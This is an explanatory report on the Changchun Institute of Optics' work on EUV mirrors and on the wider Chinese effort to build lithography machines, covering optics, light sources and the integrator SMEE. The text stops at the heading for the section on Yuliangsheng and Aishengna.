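# The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics in China's effort to build lithography machines

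## What does an EUV machine need, and which part comes from Changchun?

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) is a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the north-eastern city of Changchun. It works on mirrors for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for sale, and export restrictions keep them out of China. The German firm Zeiss designs and builds the optics for ASML's machines, so a Chinese EUV machine would need a Chinese substitute for the Zeiss mirrors. CIOMP has worked on EUV imaging since the 1990s.

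A lithography machine (a scanner, in its modern form) projects a shrunken image of a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. How fine a line it can print depends on three quantities:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the width of the finest printable feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist and the angles at which light strikes the mask. k1 cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure.

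The best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm, with water between lens and wafer, and reach an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is 143 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and at the 0.33 NA of ASML's standard EUV machines, λ/NA is 41 nm. EUV therefore prints features about three and a half times finer at the same k1, even though its optics gather a much narrower cone of light. Chipmakers now use EUV for the generations they call 3 nm and 2 nm, according to *EUV Lithography Science*, an overview from CXRO, the X-ray optics centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

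### The path of the light

*Global technical cooperation from the perspective of extreme ultraviolet lithography development* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASML's machine works. A carbon dioxide laser fires pulses at droplets of tin, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light in all directions. A collector mirror focuses part of this light, which then enters the illuminator.

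The illuminator has to light the mask evenly, to within 1%. It uses two mirrors, each made up of many small facets. The first splits the beam into many narrow beams, and the second makes them overlap at the mask, where their unevenness averages out. By changing which facets work together, engineers can also choose the angles from which light reaches the mask, which is one way to lower k1.

The mask is a mirror with the chip pattern on it. Light bounces off it into the projection optics, which in ASML's standard machines are six curved mirrors that shrink the pattern fourfold. These mirrors form a good image only within a thin arc, 26 mm long and one or two millimetres wide. The machine therefore sweeps the mask and wafer through the arc together, moving the mask four times as fast as the wafer, until it has printed a field of 26 × 33 mm. Then it steps to the next field. Meanwhile, the machine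 measures the surface of the next wafer on a second stage.

All of this happens in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, and a lens would hardly bend it because every material has a refractive index close to 1 at these wavelengths. The machine therefore uses mirrors. A plain metal surface reflects almost no EUV light that hits it head-on, so the mirrors are coated with a stack of very thin layers, usually alternating molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little light, and these reflections reinforce each other if each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick. In *极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究*, a CIOMP paper, 金, 马 and colleagues (2002) chose 81 layers for their first EUV device, with each pair 6.7 nm thick, to reflect 13 nm light.

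Even a very good coating of this kind reflects only about 70% of the light, so two mirrors pass about 49% and six pass about 12%. A scanner also has a collector, two faceted mirrors and a mask, which bring the total to ten reflections and leave less than 3% of the light.

Small differences in how much light the coatings reflect greatly affect how much reaches the wafer. *EUVL Activities in China*, a 2013 conference survey by Li Yanqiu of the Beijing Institute of Technology, reports that CIOMP's coatings reflected 65%. At that rate, two mirrors pass 42% of the light, six pass 7.5% and ten pass 1.3%. With ten mirrors, coatings that reflect 65% instead of 70% deliver less than half as much light to the wafer, so the light source would have to be about twice as powerful to compensate. The papers behind the 65% figure date from 2002 and 2008, and the coatings may well have improved since.

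### Three results, 2002 to 2017

CIOMP's 2002 device was a proof of concept. A laser fired ten pulses a second at a rotating copper target, a nickel-coated mirror directed the resulting EUV light through a mask, and two spherical mirrors shrank the image tenfold. Modern EUV masks reflect light rather than transmit it. 金 and colleagues explain that they used spherical mirrors because CIOMP could not yet make the aspheric mirrors a useful machine needs. The curvature of an aspheric mirror changes from centre to edge, and its surface must be accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre.

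They designed the device to resolve better than 0.1 micrometre over a spot 0.1 mm across, but it printed features of 0.75 micrometre, more than seven times as large. The 0.75 figure comes from a CIOMP doctoral thesis cited by 李, 南 and colleagues (2023) in *极紫外光刻机曝光系统光学设计研究与进展*, a review of EUV optical design also from Li Yanqiu's group in Beijing. The 2002 paper attributes the shortfall to errors in the mirrors. Each surface had to be accurate to about 2 nm from peak to valley, but the finished ones were accurate only to 5 nm. After assembly, the wavefront error, meaning how far the light leaving the optics departs from its ideal shape, was about 18 nm, more than one wavelength of the light the mirrors were supposed to focus. 金 and colleagues blamed their interferometer, the instrument for checking mirror shape, which was too coarse to show the errors they still had to polish away, and they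 were already building a better one.

In the 2013 survey, Li lists a two-mirror system that CIOMP had reported by 2007, with an NA of 0.1 and 250 nm lines. The formula gives a k1 of 1.85 for that result. Nearly perfect optics under ordinary illumination print at a k1 of about 0.6, which at this NA would give lines of about 80 nm. The American Engineering Test Stand, a research machine with the same NA, had printed 100 nm features in 2001, using four mirrors and a slit 26 mm long.

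The third result is the one people usually cite. In 2008 China's national programme for chipmaking equipment, the 02 Project, took up EUV as forward-looking research, and CIOMP led the work on its key technologies with at least six partner institutes. The project passed its acceptance review in 2017. By then CIOMP had built a two-mirror projection system with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm RMS (root mean square, a kind of average over the whole beam) and had printed 32 nm lines in resist. Both figures appear in a review article by 李 and colleagues, who took them from an institute notice about on-site tests before the acceptance review, so they are official claims by the team that built the optics. The resist was a separate 02 Project task. Experts accepted the work on it by the academy's Institute of Chemistry and two partners in May 2018, according to an official notice, 中国科学院化学研究所's *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收*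 (2018).

A wavefront error of 0.75 nm is one eighteenth of the EUV wavelength. Opticians often convert such an error into a Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a focused spot with what perfect optics would give. For small errors the ratio is roughly 1 − (2πσ/λ)², where σ is the wavefront error and λ is the wavelength, which gives 0.88 here. Optics are usually called "diffraction-limited" if the ratio is at least 0.8, which corresponds to an error of one fourteenth of a wavelength or less. In about fifteen years, CIOMP had reduced its error from more than a full wavelength to comfortably within that limit.

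The review does not give the NA of these optics, which is needed to calculate k1. Wang's *EUVL Activities in China*, a 2015 survey from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics (SIOM) with the same title as Li's, lists a likely candidate, a CIOMP imaging system with an NA of 0.25, fivefold reduction and a field of 0.5 × 0.3 mm. If this is the system that went through acceptance, 32 nm lines mean a k1 of 0.59. Good optics should achieve about that with ordinary illumination, so the mirrors, which had limited the device in 2002, probably no longer did.

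The identification is an inference, and one number seems inconsistent with it. Wang gives a wavefront error of 0.23 nm RMS, less than a third of the later figure of 0.75 nm. The simplest explanation is that 0.23 nm belongs to the design and 0.75 nm is the bound that the finished hardware met in the test, so 0.23 nm is probably a calculated value rather than a measurement of what CIOMP built.

### From two mirrors to six

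Small test tools like this let researchers develop resists and masks years before a full scanner exists. Naulleau, Goldberg and colleagues (2006) gave that reason in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Capabilities at the Advanced Light Source* for installing one with an NA of 0.3 at Berkeley. It used the Micro-Exposure Tool (MET) optics, which American national laboratories had developed with Zeiss by 2004. Those optics also had two mirrors and printed 32 nm lines. By that comparison, CIOMP was about thirteen years behind.

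The table compares both test tools with two ASML machines: the pre-production NXE:3100, which ASML began installing at customers' sites in 2011, and the later NXE:3600D. The ASML and MET wavefront figures come from 李 and colleagues. The k1 values follow from the formula.

| Optics | Mirrors | NA | Field on the wafer | Wavefront error (RMS) | Finest lines | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET, 2004 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.6 mm | 0.4 nm | 32 nm | 0.71 |
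| CIOMP, 2017 | 2 | 0.25 (inferred) | 0.3 × 0.5 mm (inferred) | below 0.75 nm | 32 nm | 0.59 |
| ASML NXE:3100 | 6 | 0.25 | 26 × 33 mm | below 0.8 nm | 27 nm | 0.50 |
| ASML NXE:3600D | 6 | 0.33 | 26 × 33 mm | below 0.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |

The CIOMP optics and those of the NXE:3100 have similar wavefront errors, but the comparison is misleading because the figures cover very different fields. ASML's figure holds for six mirrors along a slit 26 mm long, while CIOMP's holds for two mirrors over a patch smaller than a grain of rice. The field that a scanner prints in one sweep has more than 5,000 times the area of that patch. Two mirrors have too few surfaces to correct the image over a wide slit at high NA, so designers moved to four mirrors and then to six.

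Each mirror in a six-mirror system must be much more accurate than in a two-mirror system. A bump on a mirror changes the length of the light's path by twice the bump's height, because the light covers that distance on the way in and again on the way out. If the errors of N mirrors are independent, the total wavefront error is about 2 × √N times the error of a single surface. A two-mirror system with a total wavefront error of 0.75 nm therefore allows each surface an error of 0.27 nm. For six mirrors and a total of 0.2 nm, the allowance is 0.04 nm, a fraction of the width of an atom, with no margin for errors from mounting or heat.

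Published Chinese polishing results from the mid-2010s were some way short of this. The best figure Wang lists is 0.314 nm RMS, from ion-beam polishing at the National University of Defense Technology. That is roughly good enough for a two-mirror test tool. Measurement was also a limit. Wang lists two of CIOMP's methods for testing mirror surfaces, with errors of 0.8 and 0.1 nm RMS, and even the better one is too coarse to verify a surface to 0.04 nm.

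Coating is also harder in a full-field system, because the mirrors are large (up to almost 400 mm across in one CIOMP design) and light strikes different parts of them at different angles. The thickness of the layers has to vary across the surface to match those angles. In 2002 金 and colleagues could use a uniform coating because the angles in their small device varied so little. All six mirrors must also reflect best at the same wavelength. A 1% error in layer thickness shifts a mirror's peak wavelength by about 1%, or 0.13 nm, and six mirrors with mismatched peaks pass less light than the simple multiplication gives.

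The mirrors must then be aligned. Each can shift along three axes and tilt about three, so a two-mirror system can be misaligned in 12 ways and a six-mirror system in 36. CIOMP already needed computer-aided alignment for its two spherical mirrors in 2002, because conventional methods were not accurate enough.

The last difference is heat, which barely affects a test tool that makes single exposures without scanning. Each mirror absorbs the 30 to 35% of the light that it does not reflect, so it warms up and bends. 李 and colleagues review simulations of this effect in production. In one study of six-mirror optics at 100 wafers an hour, the hottest mirror warmed by 8.5 °C, the image shifted out of focus by 52 nm, and the added wavefront error was 0.32 nm, more than the whole error of an NXE:3600D. Later work at 125 wafers an hour put the added error at 0.39 nm. Zeiss and Nikon have described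 mirrors with internal cooling channels, and a 2015 simulation removed about 93% of the heat-induced error by combining a deformable mirror with small movements of the other mirrors and the wafer stage. But each of these remedies adds a system that has to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre.

### CIOMP's six-mirror designs

CIOMP has also been working on production-type optics, though its publications mostly describe designs rather than built hardware. *Optical system of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Wang, 2010), a review by a CIOMP designer, discussed a six-mirror system for the 22 nm generation. In *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Objective Design Based on Grouping and Graphical User Interface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) presented a design with a slit of 26 × 2 mm and a wavefront error of 0.027 wavelengths, or 0.36 nm. They divided the mirrors into groups, found a workable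 starting layout for each, then raised the NA step by step while a computer adjusted the surfaces.

A 2020 design for an NA of 0.33 and the same slit reduced the calculated error to below 0.19 nm, which on paper matches ASML. In 2021 the institute's designers published a design for an NA of 0.55, the value of ASML's newest machines, with an error below 0.42 nm. Systems of this kind with an NA of 0.55 shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. In *Design of off-axis multi-reflective optical system based on particle swarm optimization*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a search method in which many trial designs move through the range of possible layouts and are drawn towards the best ones found so far.

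A design error is calculated for perfect mirrors in perfect positions. In 2015, Li Yanqiu's group predicted with 97.7% confidence that the wavefront error of optics with an NA of 0.33 would stay under 1 nm once manufacturing and assembly errors were included. A 2022 study lowered the bound to 0.6 nm. That is still about three times the ASML figure, and it assumes that the workshop meets every tolerance in the calculation.

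李 and colleagues conclude that Chinese optical design for EUV is now at the international level, and they name CIOMP and their own institute as the places doing this work. They are assessing their own work, but the published numbers support their claim about design. Their review is much more reserved about manufacturing. They say foreign firms can design, machine, test and build EUV optics, but describe Chinese research as consisting of design, tolerance analysis and heat control. The only CIOMP hardware they list is the 2002 device and the 2017 two-mirror system.

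Work on the hardware may have gone further than the papers show. In the preface to the textbook *先进光刻机曝光系统光学设计*, 李 writes that China began designing and developing projection optics and illuminators with NAs of 0.33 and 0.55 in 2017, the year CIOMP's test optics passed their review. The preface does not name the institutes assigned the work. CIOMP was the obvious candidate, and press reports have since said that it had a role in a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but neither the preface nor these reports provide measurements of a finished six-mirror system.

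## Which Chinese light sources could feed these optics?

A scanner takes in its light at the intermediate focus, the point on which the collector mirror focuses it. Much of the light a source makes never gets there, so a figure in watts means little until one knows where in the system it applies. In *Research Progress and Development Trend of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Source*, a review from SIOM, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the power at that point, for a source in which a laser makes the plasma, as

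P_EUV ∝ P_laser × CE × T × (1 − m)

CE is the conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that leaves the plasma as usable EUV light. "Usable" means within 1% of 13.5 nm and emitted into the half-sphere facing the laser. T is the share of that light that remains after the collector, the gas in the chamber and the filters, and m is a reserve for keeping the dose steady.

According to ASML's figures, a 21.5 kW carbon dioxide laser with a conversion efficiency of 5.5 to 6% produces a little over 1,200 W of usable light from the plasma. About a fifth of it, 250 W, reaches the intermediate focus. At that power, the NXE:3600D prints 160 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². By late 2025 ASML's sources could deliver close to 600 W, according to Asia Times.

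### SIOM: a laser fired at tin

A laser-produced plasma (LPP) source such as ASML's hits each tin droplet with two laser pulses. A weak first pulse spreads the droplet out, and a much stronger second pulse heats the tin to about 30 electronvolts, or roughly 350,000 °C. At that temperature, tin atoms lose around ten electrons each, and the resulting ions radiate strongly near 13.5 nm.

Wang reported in the 2015 survey that SIOM had a generator producing 20,000 droplets a second, each about 0.1 mm across, and had obtained EUV light from a basic set-up. Commercial droplets are about a third as wide. SIOM aimed for 10 W at 50,000 to 100,000 pulses a second. ASML's source fires 50,000 times a second.

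SIOM's best-known result since then comes from the group of Lin Nan, who studied under Anne L'Huillier, a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in physics. Lin worked at ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021 and then became deputy director of a laser laboratory at SIOM. Asia Times reports that Lin moved to Beihang University in Beijing in October 2025.

Lin's group wants to replace the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state laser, which emits at 1,064 nm instead of 10,600 nm. Solid-state lasers are compact, widely used in Chinese industry, and turn about 20% of their electricity into light, against less than 5% for carbon dioxide lasers. But their shorter wavelength lets the beam reach plasma about a hundred times as dense, because the maximum electron density a laser beam can penetrate is proportional to the inverse square of its wavelength. This denser plasma reabsorbs much of its own EUV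 light and spreads the rest over a wider band, most of which the mirrors cannot reflect.

In *1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究*, Hu, He and colleagues (2025), from Lin's group, fired 5.8-nanosecond laser pulses of up to 600 mJ at solid tin, moving the target so that each pulse hit a fresh spot. A pulse that is too weak strips too few electrons from the tin, while one that is too strong shifts the emission to shorter wavelengths. They measured a conversion efficiency of 3.42% at an intermediate intensity of 8.24 × 10¹⁰ W/cm².

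Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, called this a major breakthrough. The group's own comparison is more modest, placing its figure slightly above the 3.2% that the Dutch research centre ARCNL reached with a similar laser in 2019, but below the 4.9% from the University of Central Florida in 2007 and a recent 4.7% from Utsunomiya University in Japan. ARCNL also had the harder task, because it used droplets. Asia Times reported that Lin's group also used droplets, but Hu and colleagues describe a solid target throughout. Droplets suit a scanner better because they can supply the 50,000 fresh targets it needs each second and they throw off less debris.

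The experiment was a long way from a working source in power as well. At 3.42%, even a full 600 mJ pulse yields only about 20 mJ of usable EUV light. Hu and colleagues give no repetition rate. Lamp-pumped lasers of this type commonly fire about ten times a second, which would make 0.2 W at the plasma. For 250 W at the intermediate focus, assuming that a fifth of the light arrives there as in ASML's machines, the laser would have to supply

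250 W / (0.0342 × 0.2) ≈ 37 kW

The laser power needed depends on how much of the light is assumed to arrive. *延时可调的双波长激光与 Sn 靶作用的极紫外辐射特性* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also from Lin's group, gives the power of the carbon dioxide laser behind a 250 W source as 30 kW instead of 21.5 kW. That implies that only about 15% of the light arrives, in which case the solid-state laser would need about 49 kW.

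A 37 kW laser firing 50,000 pulses a second would deliver 0.73 J per pulse, not much more than the laboratory laser already gave, but the repetition rate would have to rise several thousandfold. Hu and colleagues say kilowatt solid-state lasers are fairly mature, and they expect lasers of ten kilowatts or more in future. By the same arithmetic, a 1 kW laser at 3% conversion efficiency would deliver about 6 W, enough for exposure tests and for inspecting masks. If built, a 37 kW solid-state laser would draw about 185 kW of electricity, less than the 430 kW or more that ASML's 21.5 kW laser draws, even with the lower conversion efficiency.

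The maximum conversion efficiency depends mainly on spectral purity, the share of the plasma's EUV emission that falls in the usable band. Roughly half of the light goes into the half-sphere facing the laser, so the efficiency cannot exceed half the purity. Hu and colleagues measured a purity of 7.04%, which sets a limit of 3.52%, and their efficiency was already close to that. ARCNL has measured a purity of about 13%, which is why the group thinks 6% efficiency is possible in principle.

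Wang and colleagues tried firing a weak green pulse just before the main one. Purity rose from 7% to about 12%, but efficiency reached only 3.1%, which was 4% higher than without the extra pulse. The first pulse makes the plasma thinner, which lets more light out, but it also leaves a cold cloud around the plasma that absorbs some of that light.

A longer wavelength looks more promising. Mostafa, Behnke and colleagues (2023), in *Production of 13.5 nm light with 5% conversion efficiency*, used 2 µm light on preshaped tin droplets and came close to the commercial figure. Simulations in *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) put the optimum near 4 µm. But a longer wavelength would require a different laser from the one Lin's group uses, and that laser would also have to reach tens of kilowatts.

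The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, which grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, has shown something closer to a complete LPP source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes the prototype it presented in October 2026, which has an output of more than 15 W and, by the company's account, 90% domestic components. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

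If the 15 W is the power at the intermediate focus, the prototype has passed SIOM's 2015 goal, and ASML's sources are about forty times as powerful. If it is the power at the plasma, perhaps 3 W would reach a scanner. Even with 15 W at the intermediate focus, a machine with optics as good as ASML's would print only about ten to fourteen wafers an hour, assuming that exposure takes up most of the time spent on each wafer. That would be enough for a laboratory to develop resists and processes, but too slow for a chip factory.

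Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, pointed out that the Korean firm Esol could also truthfully announce that it had printed a pattern with a home-made EUV source, and that this would mean little for chip production.

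### Harbin: an electric discharge

A discharge-produced plasma (DPP) source heats the plasma with an electric current instead of a laser. The current, a pulse of thousands of amperes lasting about a tenth of a microsecond, creates a magnetic field around itself that pushes the charged particles inwards. This process, called a Z-pinch, collapses the plasma into a thin, hot column that gives off EUV light.

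Zhao Yongpeng's group at Harbin Institute of Technology began work on such sources in 2008, partly with money from the 02 Project. The group chose xenon because it is a gas at room temperature and needs no laser to vaporise it, although tin converts energy into EUV light far better. *13.5 nm Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source Based on Discharge Produced Xe Plasma* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that fires up to 1,000 times a second. Xenon flows into a ceramic tube 5 mm wide and 6 mm long, a small first pulse ionises it, and the main pulse then pinches it. The prototype emitted about 1.4 W into the half-sphere, fluctuating by 26% either way, and the group estimated about 0.1 W at the intermediate focus. The group meant it for inspecting masks and optics, which takes much less light than a scanner needs.

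Their measurements also show why the power is hard to raise. Raising the current from 16,000 to 30,000 amperes in the laboratory set-up made the EUV light 2.7 times as strong. But a larger current erodes the tube and electrodes faster and heats them more, so the group settled for a moderate current in the prototype. Even then, at high repetition rates the current dropped, the discharge became unstable and electronic components wore out early. After 1,500 discharges, which the prototype completes in 1.5 seconds, a test wafer in the chamber carried deposits of aluminium and oxygen from the tube and electrodes.

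Harbin researchers were also studying laser-assisted discharges in tin (LDP) by 2014. A laser first vaporises a little tin between the electrodes, and the current then pinches the vapour. The electrodes are usually rotating discs that carry a film of liquid tin. The rotation spreads the heat, and the film replaces the metal that each discharge removes. This solves part of the erosion problem but creates tin debris.

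Press reports now credit Harbin with an LDP source of about 100 W. Asia Times attributes the figure to unnamed "Chinese media" and does not specify where in the system the source delivers that power. In discharge sources, roughly 7 to 10% of the light from the plasma reaches the intermediate focus, judging by Zhao's prototype and an earlier German commercial source. So 100 W at the plasma would leave 7 to 10 W at the intermediate focus, in the same range as the Langdao Silex prototype. Delivering 100 W at the intermediate focus would require at least 1,000 W at the plasma, some 700 times what Harbin published in 2018. It is much more plausible that the 100 W refers to power at the plasma, though no published measurement supports either reading.

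Heat is a further problem for the second reading. In *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究*, 王, 玄 and colleagues (2024), at a research institute in Guangdong, simulated a laser-triggered tin discharge with a conversion efficiency of 0.23%. If that is the share of electrical energy that becomes usable light, producing 100 W at the plasma would take about 43 kW of electricity, and 1,000 W would take about 430 kW. A better-tuned source would need less, but most of the energy would still end up as heat and debris within millimetres of the electrodes. An LPP source also wastes most of its energy, but its plasma forms well away from any solid part.

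According to Zhao and colleagues, an LDP source on ASML's NXE:3100 at first delivered only 4 to 5 W at the intermediate focus, and ASML's next machine used LPP. Analysts cited by Asia Times see discharge sources as tools for inspecting masks and testing resists.

### Tsinghua: electrons in a storage ring

The third route uses electrons travelling close to the speed of light instead of a plasma. The electrons give off light when magnets bend their path, and an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles, makes them emit at a chosen wavelength. In an ordinary storage ring, the electrons in a bunch are spread over many wavelengths of that light, so the waves they emit are out of step and the total power grows only in proportion to the number of electrons, N.

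If all the electrons sit within a small fraction of a wavelength, the waves add up crest to crest. N electrons then produce N times the electric field of one, and since power goes with the square of the field, they produce N² times the power. For cases in between,

P = P₁ × [N + N(N − 1)b²]

P₁ is the power from a single electron, and the bunching factor b runs from 0 for evenly spread electrons to 1 for perfectly packed ones.

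Steady-state microbunching (SSMB) aims to keep electrons packed in this way turn after turn. An SSMB ring holds its bunches together with laser light instead of the radio waves used in an ordinary ring. The light's much shorter wavelength allows much shorter bunches.

Researchers from Tsinghua and Berlin tested the mechanism at the Metrology Light Source, a storage ring in Berlin, and published the result in *Nature* in 2021. They modulated a stored electron beam once with a 1,064 nm laser, and one turn later the electrons had formed microbunches and were radiating in phase. A second paper, in 2024, tested the underlying theory further. The experiment confirmed the principle, but no laser held the bunches in place over many turns, and the wavelengths were dozens of times longer than EUV wavelengths.

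Shorter wavelengths are much harder to produce. Deng, Chao and colleagues describe the problem with earlier designs in *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (July 2026). A gently focused ring gives bunches of 50 to 100 nm, which is too long for EUV light. Stronger focusing can reach a few nanometres but needs about 1 GW of laser power, and optical cavities, which build up laser light between mirrors, can currently store at most about 1 MW.

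Their new scheme combines the two:

1. A first laser holds the electrons in bunches about 250 nm long.
2. Magnets stretch the bunches, and a second laser raises the energy of some electrons and lowers that of others.
3. More magnets turn these differences in energy into differences in position, so that the electrons pile up in a pattern 76 times finer than the laser's 1,030 nm wavelength. That is about 13.5 nm.
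4. The electrons radiate in an undulator less than 2 m long.
5. A third laser and further magnets reverse steps 2 and 3, and the bunches go round again.

If the bunches are stretched first, a much weaker laser is enough, and the design needs about 1 MW in the cavity. With an electron energy of 600 MeV and an average current of 500 mA, the calculated output is 1 kW of EUV light. The bunching factor is only about 0.1, but at the peak current of 50 A, each microbunch holds about a million electrons. Nb² is therefore around 10,000, which makes the coherent part of the formula much larger than the ordinary part.

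The 1 kW figure is a calculation. Deng and colleagues expect that step 5 will not restore the bunches perfectly, and they have yet to show that such a dense beam stays stable under these conditions. The lasers must also stay synchronized with the arriving electrons to within a fraction of a wavelength. Tsinghua announced in 2021 that it had proposed an SSMB-EUV research facility for state funding under the 14th Five-Year Plan. Five years later, Deng and colleagues still treat the ring as a design problem and don't describe one under construction.

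### What each source would demand of the optics

The projection mirrors can stay much the same with any of these sources, because the illuminator evens out the light before it reaches them. The collector and the illuminator would differ greatly from source to source.

In an LPP source, the collector directly faces the exploding tin. ASML's collectors lose less than 0.05% of their reflectivity per billion pulses, according to Lin and colleagues. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take under six hours, so even this low rate could mean a loss of up to about 0.2% a day. The collector also needs a graded coating, like CIOMP's projection mirrors, because light arrives at its edge at almost 45°.

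A solid-state laser makes some of this harder. The plasma it produces gives off more light outside the usable band, some of which heats the mirrors or exposes the resist. The plasma also shines more strongly in some directions than in others, which the illuminator has to correct. The green pulse that Wang and colleagues tried helped with this unevenness. At certain delays, the plasma shone about equally in the two directions they measured.

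In Harbin's prototype, a gas jet and ten metal foils catch debris on the way to the collector. Light strikes the collector's ten nested shells at a shallow angle, at which a plain metal surface reflects well. After hand polishing, the surface still had a roughness of 4.1 nm. A longer plasma column would give more light but also a larger spot at the intermediate focus, which complicates the illuminator. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the electrodes 3 to 6 mm apart.

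A storage ring produces no tin debris and emits its light in a narrow beam, so it needs no collector of this kind. The first mirrors would have to withstand a very concentrated beam, and the illuminator would have to spread the light out and make it less coherent, because coherent light forms interference patterns that would show up on the wafer. Before transmission losses, 1 kW could supply four scanners at 250 W each, but only one at the 600 W of ASML's recent sources. The magnets that keep the electron beam compact would by themselves take up 52 m of the ring, so a chipmaker would have to build the factory around the source. A fault in the ring would also stop every scanner at once.

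## Who builds China's complete lithography machines, and whose lenses do they use?

The company that builds a complete lithography machine is called the integrator. It makes some parts, buys others, and gets the light source, optics, stages, alignment sensors and software to work together in a machine that a chip factory can run day and night. For twenty years China's integrator was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), and since 2022 a start-up called Yuliangsheng has been one too. A state-owned company, Aishengna, has reportedly taken in engineers from both.

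ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour with an overlay (the error in placing one layer of a chip on top of another) of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At that speed each wafer gets 11 seconds. A wafer holds 80 to 100 fields, so the machine has little more than a tenth of a second for each. The wafer has to move under the lens at about 0.3 metres a second or more and the mask at over a metre a second, and the two must stay synchronized to within a nanometre or two. The lens also warms up and the wafer is never quite flat, so the machine has to keep measuring and correcting for both over thousands of wafers in a row. Companies publish very little about how they design these systems to work together, according to the textbook by 李 and colleagues, so a newcomer has to learn much of it by running wafers.

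Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the best public test of China's ability to build complete lithography machines. They are the most advanced kind that China reportedly produces, and chipmakers are trying them out. Much of the work on stages, alignment and software would carry over to an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, but the vacuum and the mirrors would be new.

The water between lens and wafer is there to raise the numerical aperture:

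NA = n × sin θ

Here n is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, and θ is the angle between the outermost rays and the vertical. In air n is 1, so the NA cannot exceed 1. Water has an index of 1.44 at 193 nm, so at an NA of 1.35 the outermost rays arrive at 70°. Raising the NA from 0.75, the value for SMEE's older dry machine, to 1.35 lowers the limit for dense lines in a single exposure from 64 nm to 36 nm.

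The "28 nm" in a "28 nm" immersion machine refers to a chip generation whose tightest wires are about 45 nm wide. The machine does not print dense 28 nm lines in a single exposure. To make 7 nm chips with such a machine, a factory has to expose the same layer several times and interleave the patterns, so the alignment between them, called overlay, becomes critical. If a factory uses two exposures to print 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps, an overlay error of 2.5 nm makes one gap 17.5 nm wide and the next 22.5 nm. An error of 15 nm leaves one gap just 5 nm wide, and the chip probably fails.

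### SMEE: from 90 nm towards 28 nm

SMEE was founded in 2002, the year China's science ministry launched a project to build a 193 nm machine. That project fell well short, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The 02 Project resumed the work in 2008. By 2011, SMEE's engineers had a prototype, the SSA600/10, with an NA of 0.75. *New 0.75 NA ArF scanning lithographic tool* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) describes a scanner whose illuminator can switch continuously between conventional and off-axis light. The scanner needs this flexibility because printing 90 nm lines at an NA of 0.75 requires a k1 of 0.35. A research centre in Shanghai later used a 90 nm prototype to print patterns in resist.

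Accounts differ on whether chip factories adopted SMEE's dry 193 nm machines, the SSA600 series. Tom's Hardware describes the series as in mass production by May 2025. AI Futures Project found negligible sales and no evidence that SMEE had shipped any dry 193 nm machines. The second account fits better with the rest of SMEE's record. Most of its customers have used its machines to package chips, a business it spun off in 2025 as AMIES. A 248 nm machine brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. Even in i-line machines, which use 365 nm light to make older chips, SMEE has only 4% of the world market, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

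The firmest figures come from a government contract of December 2025, under which SMEE was to supply a 248 nm machine for 110 million yuan (about $16 million). The machine was to have a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's flagship. Its model number contained "800", which led to rumours that it was the long-awaited 28 nm machine.

That machine, the SSA800, has a less certain history. 李 and colleagues say China's immersion programme began in 2017, with a target of an NA of 1.35 and chips of 28 to 14 nm. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had succeeded, then promptly deleted the post. At the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, SMEE reportedly said customers were in the final stage of validating the machine. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a post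 on East Money, a Chinese investors' site, for this claim.

DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim, made in November 2026, that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end machines came from Chinese suppliers and that the machines were moving into volume production. Front-end machines pattern the chip itself rather than its packaging. The percentage is a weak measure of self-sufficiency, because a machine could reach 95% and still depend on a foreign lens or laser. It also covers SMEE's whole front-end range, and simpler machines may strongly affect the figure. The figure is SMEE's own, and CSIS points out that good news helps Chinese firms in this field win recognition and funding from Beijing.

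### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

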